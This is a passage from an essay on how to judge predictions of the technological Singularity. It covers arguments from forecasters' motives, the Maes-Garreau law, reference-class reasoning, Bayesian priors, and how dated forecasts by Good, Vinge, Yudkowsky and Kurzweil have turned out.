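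On the second assumption, Kelly argued that a mind built to do everything cannot match specialized ones, because engineering always involves trade-offs. Later results partly contradict him. OpenAI said it had entered the programming contest with models it had not trained specifically for it. But specialized chess programs still easily beat general language models.

Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI advances level by level, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity. Kelly pointed out that this is almost the opposite of an explosion, since the effort grows exponentially while AI advances only one level at a time. This objection counts more against Kurzweil's school than against Good's, and it depends on how a level is defined.

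The fifth counterclaim is the most damaging. Kelly called the belief that only a lack of intelligence limits progress "thinkism." Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles, and no one can speed up a living cell's metabolism. He argued that inventing better minds also takes experiments, data, and trial and error. Like Ord's work on cycles, this argument concerns how long each round of research takes.

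Kelly applied his demand for evidence unevenly. He expected proponents to show that the limit of intelligence lies far above people, but he supported the alternative mainly by asking, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He also predicted that only human-like wet tissue could produce very human-like thought. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found his case unconvincing. It did not consider the Singularity imminent, but thought it almost certain that machines would eventually surpass people.

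Like Bringsjord and colleagues, Kelly allowed that the event might happen, though he called it highly unlikely. He supported work on making AI safe, just as he supported watching for asteroids. His estimate is an engineering forecast, and calling it religious adds little. Many scientific conjectures begin without evidence, and people don't call them religions.

Kelly's title refers to the Pacific islanders who saw military aircraft bring in supplies during the Second World War and later prayed for them to return. The comparison is awkward for his argument, because the islanders had excellent evidence that the cargo existed but were wrong about what made it come. People who await a superhuman AI have never seen one, but they can say a lot about how engineers might build it. Kelly described the Singularity as a religious idea "at this moment", which suggests he thought new evidence could make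 it a scientific one.

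## Judging a prediction by its motives and by similar past predictions

People without the time or training to assess an argument about AI research often judge the Singularity by asking why anyone would want to believe in it, or how often similar predictions have come true. The answers can be evidence even though they don't measure what machines can do. Similarly, a patient who can't follow the chemistry of a new drug can sensibly ask who paid for the trial and how the company's earlier drugs turned out.

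### When a motive counts against a belief

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring shape of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence for a chemical structure, but chemists have since confirmed the ring by other methods.

The origin of a belief does sometimes matter. Suppose Anna believes it is ten past four because she looked at a clock, and then learns that the clock stopped last week. It may still be ten past four, but she no longer has any reason to think so, because the clock would have shown that time whatever the time was. A debunking argument similarly identifies a cause that would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. This removes the believer's justification without showing that the belief is false. The belief can still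 be justified by independent evidence, as Anna's would be if she had also checked her phone.

To debunk belief in the Singularity, a critic therefore has to find a motive that sustains the belief and is unconnected with the truth, and must also show that the believer has no other good grounds. AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, applies the condition about truth to predicted dates for human-level AI. It says in *The Maes-Garreau Law* that wishful thinking would make these predictions less accurate because it is unrelated to when human-level AI will appear.

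Wanting the Singularity can have some effect on whether it happens, because people who want intelligent machines try to build them, just as people who longed to reach the moon built rockets. But wanting it doesn't affect whether each round of AI research yields enough to speed up the next one.

### Fear of death

Proudfoot, the philosopher who compared digital immortality with religious doctrines, explains its appeal with terror management theory. According to this theory, people control their terror of death by holding on to a worldview that promises some kind of survival. The survival can be literal, as in heaven, or symbolic, through children, a nation or work that outlasts them. Psychologists test the theory by reminding some participants of death and measuring whether they defend their beliefs more strongly than other participants. Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed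 results.

Proudfoot acknowledged that none of this falsifies the Singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies religion. Heylighen, her commentator, found the theory plausible but unnecessary, because he thought the technologists had simply borrowed the hope from religion.

Kurzweil is the obvious case for judging a prediction by its motives. In a passage quoted by NAB Amplify, a broadcasters' trade site, he expects that between 2029 and 2035, people with healthy habits and access to new treatments will reach the point where ageing no longer raises their yearly risk of dying. He turns 81 in 2029, so he is unlikely to be indifferent to whether this happens.

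Kurzweil's date for human-level AI comes from extending curves of computing power, so his method would have given a later year if computers had improved half as fast. To debunk the date by pointing to his motives, a critic would have to show that he would have named the same year anyway. Fear of death could still have influenced which curves he chose and how quickly he expects medicine to benefit. This is a good reason to examine those two steps closely, which a critic can do without knowing anything about his feelings.

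The theory also fits too many beliefs. It applies to any comforting view of the world, including the view that death gives life its meaning, which Kurzweil dismisses as the "deathist meme". It also struggles to explain why some people expect superintelligence to kill everyone, since fear of death should make them want to reject that prediction. One could answer that they gain symbolic immortality by trying to save the world, but then both hope and dread confirm the theory, and it gives no reason to doubt one more than the other.

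### Money and status

The heads of AI companies raise money from investors, so they have a reason to announce that a great change is near. The more likely they would be to say this even if it were false, the weaker their testimony is as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company head would announce the Singularity with 90% probability if it had begun and with 80% probability if it had not. A listener who thought there was a 20% chance that it had begun should raise that to about 22% after the announcement. If the same person announced that progress had stalled, the listener should take much more notice, because saying so would cost the company money.

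This discount applies only to claims that others must take on trust. A measurement that outsiders can repeat is equally good evidence whoever paid for it. Financial motives also can't explain how the idea began, since neither Good in 1965 nor Vinge in 1993 had an AI company to promote.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested in a 2008 post, quoted in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010), that people like to reason from the details of a case because it shows off their knowledge and abilities, even after learning that a simple comparison with past cases works better. They then explain why their own case is an exception, as people did when they said the old rules did not apply to the dot-com economy. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's accusation makes it shameful to rely on a detailed argument before anyone has found a fault in it. He has a point, because experts would talk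 about details whether they wanted to show off or had noticed something important.

### Motives for disbelief

Critics have motives too. Someone who expects no Singularity need not worry that machines will make a career worthless or a child's future unrecognizable. A scholar who has called AI overhyped for thirty years would be embarrassed to see it succeed. Anissimov accuses Bringsjord and his co-authors of "human exceptionalism," but he doesn't show that their arguments depend on it, and the charge about fear of death has the same weakness.

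*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, treats warnings about AI as less important to policymakers because they resemble earlier prophecies, and values them mainly for what they reveal about old, buried fears. Thelot says such stories follow a six-stage pattern, from a flawed world through prophecy and crisis to a last-minute rescue and utopia. One example of a secular rescue is scientists working out how to divert an asteroid. But asteroids do hit the Earth, and an astronomer's warning would fit the pattern whether or not the calculation was correct.

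A proponent could question Thelot's motives too. The essay argues that present-day AI makes inequality worse, for example through facial recognition that misidentifies Black and brown faces, so they could say that Thelot dismisses future dangers to keep attention on present ones. Even if that were true, it wouldn't make the facial recognition more accurate or the warnings about future dangers better founded.

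The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a prominent sceptic, labels some technologies "NIML", for "Not In My Lifetime", which *predictions scorecard* defines as after 31 December 2049, when he would be 95. He gives many of his other forecasts definite dates and publicly marks them as those dates arrive. That practice is a better guide to how seriously he takes being wrong than the NIML label, which a suspicious reader could see as a way to avoid being held to account for his doubts.

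### The Maes-Garreau law

Claims about motive are rarely tested, but people have tested the claim that the wish to escape death leads people to expect the Singularity. If it does, they should expect the Singularity in time to save themselves, which anyone can check by comparing their predicted dates with their ages.

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers, and she plotted each predicted date alongside the year the forecaster would turn seventy. Brooks described the talk in a book and reported that the years matched for every forecaster. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people were on the chart or how closely the years matched.

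Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, did the same with predictions of the Singularity. Half of the predicted dates fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming the forecaster lived to 100. Kelly proposed a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope about other technologies.

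In this form the law is very easy to satisfy, since a thirty-year-old conforms to it by predicting something for almost any time in the next fifty years. Kelly's own count barely supports it, because only half the predictions fit, even assuming that forecasters live to 100, which few people do. Maes had described a much more striking pattern, in which the dates cluster near the end of each forecaster's life.

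Kelly also offered an explanation that doesn't involve a wish. People find it hard to picture the world after their own death, so they expect whatever they can picture to happen before it. In Kelly's own case, at least, the wish was not enough to produce the belief. He admitted that he too hoped to survive until the Singularity and live forever, but ten years later he described the expectation of superhuman AI as close to a religious belief.

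Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the more striking pattern. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Singularity Institute, whose researchers had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of them to a single year:

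- for a range, he took the midpoint;
- for a survey of experts, he took the answer of the median expert;
- for a prediction of something slightly below or above human level, he used the date as it stood.

Armstrong and Sotala were able to estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. They subtracted each forecaster's expected year of death from the predicted year, so zero meant that AI would arrive in the year the forecaster was expected to die. Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22%, came within five years of zero. An earlier version of the analysis, in Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), found 6 of 37 predictions, or 16%, in that range.

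If the predicted dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, about 17% would have fallen in the ten-year window. With only 55 cases, the observed 22% is not clearly different from that. There was no sign of the pattern that Maes had reported.

AI Impacts checked a version of the same data in another way, by correlating people's ages with how long they predicted AI would take. If people expected AI at the end of their lives, as the law claims, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of about fifty years and a seventy-year-old a wait of about fifteen, so the correlation would be strongly negative. It was -0.017, which is almost zero.

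These results are evidence against only one form of wishful thinking. If hope led people of all ages to move the date ten years closer, comparing predictions by age wouldn't reveal it. The predictions were also about human-level AI, which doesn't save anyone's life by itself. AI Impacts thinks the law may still hold for uploading and the Singularity, which people do expect to save them, but the only evidence for uploading is the chart that Maes didn't keep. It also suggests testing whether people who think AI will be good for society expect it sooner than people who think it will be bad.

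The Singularity Institute existed to prepare for superintelligence, so a critic might distrust a study that relied on its database. Other people could address that concern by checking the data, which the researchers had published, and someone who did found a mistake.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala also looked for a career motive. A researcher who says that AI is about twenty years away gets credit for working on something important, and will probably have retired before anyone can show that the prediction was wrong. Twenty-one of the 62 predictions they labelled as expert (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they labelled as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts.

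Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. They had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and Brooks were each counted at least once as an expert and at least once as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that their comparison of experts with non-experts was based on an error. The error didn't affect their test of the Maes-Garreau law, which didn't use that column.

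Armstrong then divided an edited version of the data into four groups.

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups clearly differ. People who work on AGI are the most optimistic. Hope or ambition might explain this, but so might a selection effect, because someone who expects AGI within twenty years has more reason to choose it as a career than someone who expects it in two centuries. A reader of Armstrong's earlier post raised a similar problem with the whole database, which is that people are more likely to talk publicly about dates for AI if they think the dates are near.

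The tendency to predict human-level AI in about twenty years undermines forecasters' credibility more than fear of death does. If human-level AI is going to arrive in a particular year, the predicted wait should shrink as that year approaches. But in 2012, Armstrong found that recent forecasters expected roughly the same wait as earlier ones whose predictions had failed. Someone who says "twenty years" in 1970 and would say it again in 2010 is giving an answer that doesn't depend on the date, whatever the reason. About two-thirds of the forecasters gave some other figure, so it would be unfair to apply this criticism to all of them.

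People can also be bad at predicting AI without having a motive to favour a particular answer. According to the research on expertise that Armstrong and Sotala reviewed, experts do well when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right. In 2012, people forecasting human-level AI had neither advantage. Any doubt this casts on their forecasts applies equally to sceptics who confidently give dates a century away.

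### Predictions of a new world

The other kind of indirect evidence is what happened in a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the new one. Using it doesn't require any theory about what people want. Psychologists call this approach the outside view, as opposed to the inside view, which is an estimate based on the details of the new case itself.

The outside view has done well in experiments. In one that Yudkowsky describes, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. Asked when they usually finished such work, the students said one day before the deadline. In another experiment, planning Christmas shopping in detail made people more optimistic. Those who did so expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and those who didn't expected to finish four days before, but both groups finished three days before.

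In 2010 a LessWrong user called taw applied the same method to the Singularity. Taw argued that people have predicted the coming of a new world, good or evil, many times and have never been right. Belief in the Singularity belongs to that class, so taw concluded that its chance of being right must be very low. Taw made the same argument about beliefs in nearly all-powerful beings. On this view, arguments about self-improving machines are like the students' plans, and it's better not to be swayed by them.

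Thelot uses a similar list, Wikipedia's list of more than 200 public predictions that the world would end. Most of the predictions come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Using the list as statistical data raises two problems.

Judging a prediction by similar past predictions has two difficulties. The first is that many of the predictions depend on each other. If fifty preachers calculate a date from the same passage in the Book of Daniel, and the passage contains no information about the future, all fifty will fail for the same reason, which is closer to one failure than to fifty. The second is that if a prediction that everybody will die came true, nobody would be left to record it, so people would see no successes whether the danger was large or small. This second difficulty doesn't affect predictions of utopia, since people would still be there to record one.

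The number of successes also depends on how the class is defined. Industrialization created a world that a medieval farmer would have found incredible, but few people foresaw it, and taw was counting predictions. In a 1914 novel, H. G. Wells correctly predicted atomic bombs but wrongly predicted that a world government would follow them. His prediction is a success if the class is predictions of new weapons, but another failure if the class is predictions of a new world.

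### Past jumps in economic growth

Hanson compared the Singularity with a different set of cases. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he divided human history into eras when the population or the economy doubled at a fairly steady rate.

| Era | Time to double | Doublings | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | 9 | |
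| Farming | About 900 years | 7 | About 250-fold |
| Industry | About 15 years | 10 so far | About 60-fold |

Hanson called the two changes of era singularities. If a third followed the same pattern, growth would again speed up 60- to 250-fold. He wrote that the world economy would then double in between a week and a month, though dividing a 15-year doubling time by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. The next change already seemed overdue, judging by the number of doublings in earlier human eras. He also considered a more speculative earlier era, in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times, and this suggested that the next change would come around 2075.

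He thought it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". He also gave a reason why machines might cause the next jump. Wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so an innovation that replaced human labour would affect the whole economy, whereas even a spectacular improvement in manufacturing would affect only a small part of it.

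Hanson's class supports some versions of the Singularity more than others. His new era would begin once machines could do most mental work as well as people, even if they never became more intelligent than that. His argument did not require Good's intelligence explosion, and he considered it unlikely that one machine would improve itself in secret and take over the world. The data also count against part of Kurzweil's case. World output grew at a fairly steady rate from 1950 to 2003, without the constant acceleration that Kurzweil sees in technology.

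Hanson's figures include only two past changes of era, and people who accept them can still disagree about the chance of another in the next 15 years. If they count in doublings of the economy, there have been two changes in 26 doublings, and the economy doubles about once in 15 years, so the chance is about 1 in 13. If they count in years, there have been two changes in roughly two million years, so the chance is about 1 in 67,000. Hanson had a reason to count in doublings, which is that a bigger economy tries out more innovations, but the outside view was supposed to avoid such arguments about causes.

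Hanson has sometimes sounded as if he doesn't think a revolution is overdue. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. One of his reasons was that past innovation has usually come in many small steps.

The success rate depends on which class of past predictions is used for comparison. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered likely by the year 2000, and about 45% of them came true. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that reviewed the forecasts, warned that many were too ambiguous to score easily, and that it was unclear how obvious they would have seemed to experts at the time. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts, so they were too confident, but their success rate was still well above zero. If the Singularity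 is a prediction about technology, these forecasts seem at least as suitable a comparison as the prophecies.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky called disputes over which past cases to compare a prediction with "reference class tennis". To show how easy it is to propose a class, he offered one of his own, consisting of great changes in how design happens. Its two earlier members were the origin of life and the arrival of human designers in a world where evolution had done all the designing. Judging by that class, anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look "pathetically overconservative". He didn't claim the class was correct, but complained that people can always choose the correct one afterwards. If an AI improves itself explosively, they will say it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it was like farming, and if nothing happens,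 they will say it was like the prophecies of Daniel.

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for predicting when a student will finish their homework. A student's next essay resembles the previous ones about as much as they resemble each other, and the same habits produce all of them. He didn't think farming, industry and self-improving software were alike in this way. He thought the experiments on students didn't justify predicting the future of AI from past cases, let alone telling people to ignore other arguments. He preferred to reason about causes, even if that produced only vague predictions.

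Hanson replied that it was unfair to say he was trying to end the discussion, since he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than almost anyone else had. He thought the inside and outside views differed in degree, because every forecast uses abstractions, and "intelligence" and "self-improving" are abstractions as much as "growth era" is. He argued that people should ask how well each abstraction has worked when others used it. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to end the discussion, but maintained that the 2008 post had done so and that taw had done it more blatantly.

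Yudkowsky and Hanson both seem partly right. Yudkowsky showed that nobody can settle the question by assigning the Singularity to a class of similar past predictions. But Hanson was entitled to ask how well the causal reasoning Yudkowsky preferred has worked in the past. Long chains of reasoning about a machine that doesn't exist leave plenty of room for error, especially without feedback.

The dispute is older than these posts. In October 2005, in a thread called *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a contributor to the extropians' mailing list suggested collecting all the predictions of events that the predictors called unprecedented, then checking how many came true and how long they took. Someone replied that if a reference class isn't obvious, you can't make one up and call it an outside view. The proposal still has an advantage over most of the others, because it fixes the class before anyone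 counts the successes.

Comparing a prediction with similar past ones would also be a useful check on people who say that no reference class applies. *You are moving out of your reference class*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, accepts that base rates work for most projects and careers but argues that AI may be an exception. That may be true, but followers of failed prophets also believed their case was different, so the belief is worth little until someone identifies the difference and explains why it matters.

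One way to judge whether past failures count against a new prediction is to ask why the earlier predictions failed. A date calculated from scripture fails if scripture has no information about dates, and that failure isn't evidence against a forecast based on the speed of AI research. Past failures would be much more relevant if a single psychological process, such as a wish to be saved, had produced both the old predictions and the new one, because they would show how unreliable that process is. The argument from motive and the argument from past predictions would then support each other. But critics would need evidence that the process is the same, and the best-known attempt to find signs of it in the predicted dates found almost nothing.

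### What a starting point does to the evidence

A reference class supplies a prior, the probability someone gives to a claim before considering the evidence specific to it. The choice of prior can greatly change the conclusion, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a critic puts the Singularity in a class of 50 predictions, none of which came true. It would be a mistake to conclude that the probability is zero, because then no evidence could ever raise it, even if the event happened in front of everyone. A standard way to avoid this is the mathematician Laplace's rule of succession. After $s$ successes in $n$ cases, the chance of success in the next case is

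$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

With no successes in 50 cases, this gives 1 in 52, or about 2%. A proponent might instead choose a more favorable reference class and start at 1 in 5.

The critic and the proponent then see the same evidence and agree that it is 20 times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule for combining the two is simple if one uses odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true}$$

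A chance of 1 in 52 is odds of 1 to 51. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 51, or a probability of 20/71, about 28%. The proponent started with odds of 1 to 4, so the same multiplication gives 20 to 4, or about 83%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same facts, but the proponent now thinks the claim is probably true and the other person still thinks it is probably false.

All the numbers in this table are invented, including the priors.

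| Starting point | Prior | After evidence 2 times likelier if true | After evidence 20 times likelier if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successes in 200 cases | 1 in 202 | 1% | 9% |
| No successes in 50 cases | 1 in 52 | 4% | 28% |
| No successes in 10 cases | 1 in 12 | 15% | 65% |
| A friendlier class | 1 in 5 | 33% | 83% |

The first three rows also show why the independence of past failures matters. If 200 failed prophecies amount to ten separate attempts, because most copied the others, the same evidence leads to 65% instead of 9%.

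### Extraordinary claims and the burden of proof

Thorstad applies to the intelligence explosion the saying that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, which is correct as a statement about this arithmetic. To end up thinking a claim more likely than not, someone who starts with a probability of 1 in 52 needs evidence that is more than 51 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, and someone who starts at 1 in 5 needs evidence that is more than 4 times likelier.

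Weaker findings can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Six such findings, each only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, would raise even the critic's estimate from 2% to 56%. Six company heads repeating the same remark count for little more than one, because their remarks are not independent.

The saying doesn't settle whether the claim is extraordinary, because that depends on the reference class. It also doesn't show how strong a piece of evidence is. To judge that, we need to know what each side would have expected. Programs that win programming contests are strong evidence against a critic who said machines could never write programs, but weak evidence against Thorstad. He disputes only the explosive growth, so both he and a proponent could have expected such programs eventually.

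How much evidence someone needs depends on exactly what they claim. Ordinary evidence is enough to show that AI can help programmers write the software for the next AI system. The claim that the world economy will soon double every month needs much more evidence, and the claim that machines will recover the minds of the dead needs even more.

Critics who predict that the singularity will not happen this century also need grounds for their prediction, since they are forecasting seventy-four years of technology. If they only doubt that it will happen, they need only answer the reasons others give for expecting it. Growth will probably continue much as before next year, but Hanson's two changes of era make it less safe to assume the same for a whole century.

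Thelot's advice to policymakers would not follow even if the critic's 4% were correct. Few people would board an aircraft with a 4% chance of crashing, even if the airline had had many false alarms.

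## Dated predictions by both sides, and how they turned out

People can check a forecast only if it names an event and a date. Proponents of the Singularity have made many such forecasts since the 1960s, and most of their dates have passed. Critics have made fewer, usually with dates so far ahead that few people alive today will live to see them.

### The proponents' dates

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Some of his contemporaries expected faster progress. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years, according to *The End Is A.I.*, a sceptical Popular Science article from about 2014. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected human-level machines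 in three to eight years.

In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Vinge predicted that "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" would exist within thirty years, or by 2023. Because the writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, Vinge gave specific dates later in the paper: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The first prediction is hard to call wrong, because nobody knows whether someone could have created such an intelligence with the technology of 2023. The second has about four years left.

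Yudkowsky's date was 2021, though it isn't clear when he first gave it. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" without mentioning a year. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted a version that included the date, and a commenter on LessWrong's *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no copy from before an update in 2000. The argument resembles Solomonoff's in that once machines do the research, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before. He compared current computers with an estimate of the brain's processing power and found that "the numbers match in: 2021". Taken literally, this means computers would equal the brain in 2021 and the runaway would take another four years, until 2025. Both years have passed.

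The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made his predicted date conditional on effort. The blog post *Anticipating the singularity* (2008) mentions his 2006 talk, "Ten years to the Singularity if we really try". He gave an updated version a year later, "Nine years to the Singularity if we really really try".

| Forecaster | Prediction | Hedge or condition | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | "More probable than not" | Missed |
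| Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any human work by 1985 | None | Missed |
| Minsky, 1970 | Human-level AI by 1978 | None | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Would be "surprised" otherwise | Open |
| Yudkowsky, by 2005 | Computers match the brain in 2021 | Hoped to do it sooner | Runaway missed |
| Goertzel, 2006 | Singularity by 2016 | "If we really try" | Passed, but the condition excuses it |
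| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 | None | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | None | Open |

Some of these misses are worse than others. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident mistake scores close to 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If Good meant 55%, he scores 0.30, slightly worse than if he had said 50%, and if Simon meant 95%, he scores 0.90.

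Kurzweil is unusual among the proponents because he has not changed his dates. In 1999 he was already predicting human-level AI for 2029, and in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he repeated that date along with 2045 for the Singularity. His predicted wait for human-level AI has therefore shrunk from thirty years to three, whereas forecasters who always say "twenty years" keep moving their date later.

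In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and do well when the judges rank the candidates. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but their conversations lasted five minutes.

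The 2045 prediction has no comparable test. The science writer Michael Shermer attended a conference of believers in 2011, and his *In the Year 9595* (Shermer, 2012) describes 2045 as the year when computer intelligence is supposed to exceed that of all humanity by a billion times. In 2024 Kurzweil told interviewers that human intelligence would expand a millionfold by 2045. Since intelligence has no agreed unit, it is hard to see how anyone could show in 2045 that either figure was wrong.

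### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil gets his dates from his law of accelerating returns, the idea that each advance makes the next one easier. For example, engineers use computers to design better chips. As the technology gets cheaper, more people buy it and more money goes into developing it, which speeds up progress again. Any technology eventually reaches its limits, but by then the demand for progress has produced a replacement.

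His main example is computing. According to *Technological singularity*, an archived encyclopedia entry, he extends Moore's law backwards from integrated circuits through transistors, vacuum tubes and relays to electromechanical machines. He argues that growth stayed exponential through each change of technology, so it should continue through the next. A forecaster can then estimate how much computing the brain does and use the trend to predict the year when machines will match it.

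Even large errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power hardly change the predicted date. If computing power doubles every year, someone who underestimates the brain a hundredfold is wrong by less than seven years, since seven doublings multiply the power by 128. This makes the method look much safer than it is. Yudkowsky, who had once used it himself, attacked it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, partly through an imaginary conversation with Hans Moravec set in 1988. Moravec expected supercomputers to perform ten trillion operations a second by about 2010, and thought that this would be enough for human-level AI. Supercomputers reached that speed by 2008, but there was still no human-level AI in 2010.

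Yudkowsky's explanation is that the date of AGI depends on the available computing power, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind needs given that knowledge. The graph shows only computing power. He thought people could predict that AGI would come eventually, but that they "almost never" get the timing of a new development right until it is about two years away. Some people said nuclear weapons and powered flight couldn't be achieved for fifty years when they were two years away.

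Predictions about computer hardware have a mixed record. In *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 report, Horgan, a critic of the singularity, estimated that the brain performs about 10 quadrillion operations a second and that supercomputers would pass this within a decade if trends continued. Japan's K computer did so in 2011. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2019 a $1,000 machine would perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second. A graphics card at roughly that price in 2019 performed about 13 trillion, or around 100 trillion at the low precision that AI programs can use. Kurzweil's law is supposed to predict this quantity best, but his figure was too high by a factor of at least 200.

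### How many Kurzweil got right

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his earlier predictions. He called 115 of them entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Adding the first two groups gave him a success rate of 86%.

Stuart Armstrong, who had analysed the dates people gave for AI, asked volunteers to grade the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They rated the predictions for 2009 as much less accurate than Kurzweil had. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 predictions for 2019 and rated more than half of them plainly false.

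Part of the gap comes from comparing different years, because a twenty-year forecast is harder than a ten-year one. The predictions are also worded in ways that can be graded differently. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. Dictation software worked by then, but most people still typed, so the grade depends on whether the grader is judging the technology or its adoption. Kurzweil often predicted that a technology would be both available and in general use, and he tended to be right about availability but too early about general use. Both matter when judging an engineering forecast. A working prototype shows that the mechanism is sound, but Kurzweil also predicted widespread changes that mostly hadn't happened by the dates he gave.

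Kurzweil had an obvious interest in a high score. The volunteers didn't, but they had heard about the project and felt like helping, so they weren't a representative group of graders. The best check would have been to agree on the grading rules in 1999.

### Exponentials and S-curves

Papworth compared Yudkowsky's calculation with an old joke about Elvis impersonators, whose number had grown from 170 to 85,000 and at that rate would reach a third of the world's population by 2019. Theodore Modis makes the same point mathematically in "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", a chapter in the volume that Eden and colleagues edited. He argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever, and that what looks like an exponential is the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply, slows down and levels off at a ceiling.

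The two curves are almost identical at first. Let $p$ be the fraction of the ceiling that an S-curve of the standard (logistic) kind has reached. The exponential that matches its beginning is then higher by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

| S-curve's share of its ceiling | Exponential is higher by | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 5% | 5% | 20-fold |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7-fold |
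| 25% | 33% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 100% | 2-fold |

The row for 13% shows Modis's calculation. Measurements of technology are rough, so a gap of 15% is about the smallest anyone could expect to notice. A forecaster whose data still fit an exponential can therefore count on growth of a little over sevenfold. That is nearly three more doublings, whereas Kurzweil's billionfold increase needs thirty.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. Under his law, a new curve starts as the old one flattens, so the series as a whole stays exponential. Modis thinks the series itself adds up to a larger S-curve. Neither can settle this from the shape of the data, because the table applies to the larger curve too. Anyone predicting the ceiling needs a reason for it, such as the physical limits on chips that Thorstad describes.

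According to The Daily Omnivore's *Rapture of the Nerds*, Modis and another physicist, Jonathan Huebner, made the more specific claim that innovation was already slowing down. The article's evidence is that the clock speeds of computer chips had stalled because faster chips would melt. Clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, but chipmakers responded by putting more processors on each chip. This suited AI particularly well, since training a neural network involves huge numbers of calculations that can run side by side. The predicted slowdown has so far not happened in computing or AI. For innovation in general, the forecast is too vague to score because nobody agrees on how to count innovations, though Thorstad's figures on drug and chip research fit it better than the history of AI does.

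Vinge said in advance that if hardware performance levelled off in the early 2000s, this would count against his forecast. Clock speeds stalled, but performance did not otherwise level off, so Vinge passed this test, which was easier than the one set for 2030.

### The critics' predictions

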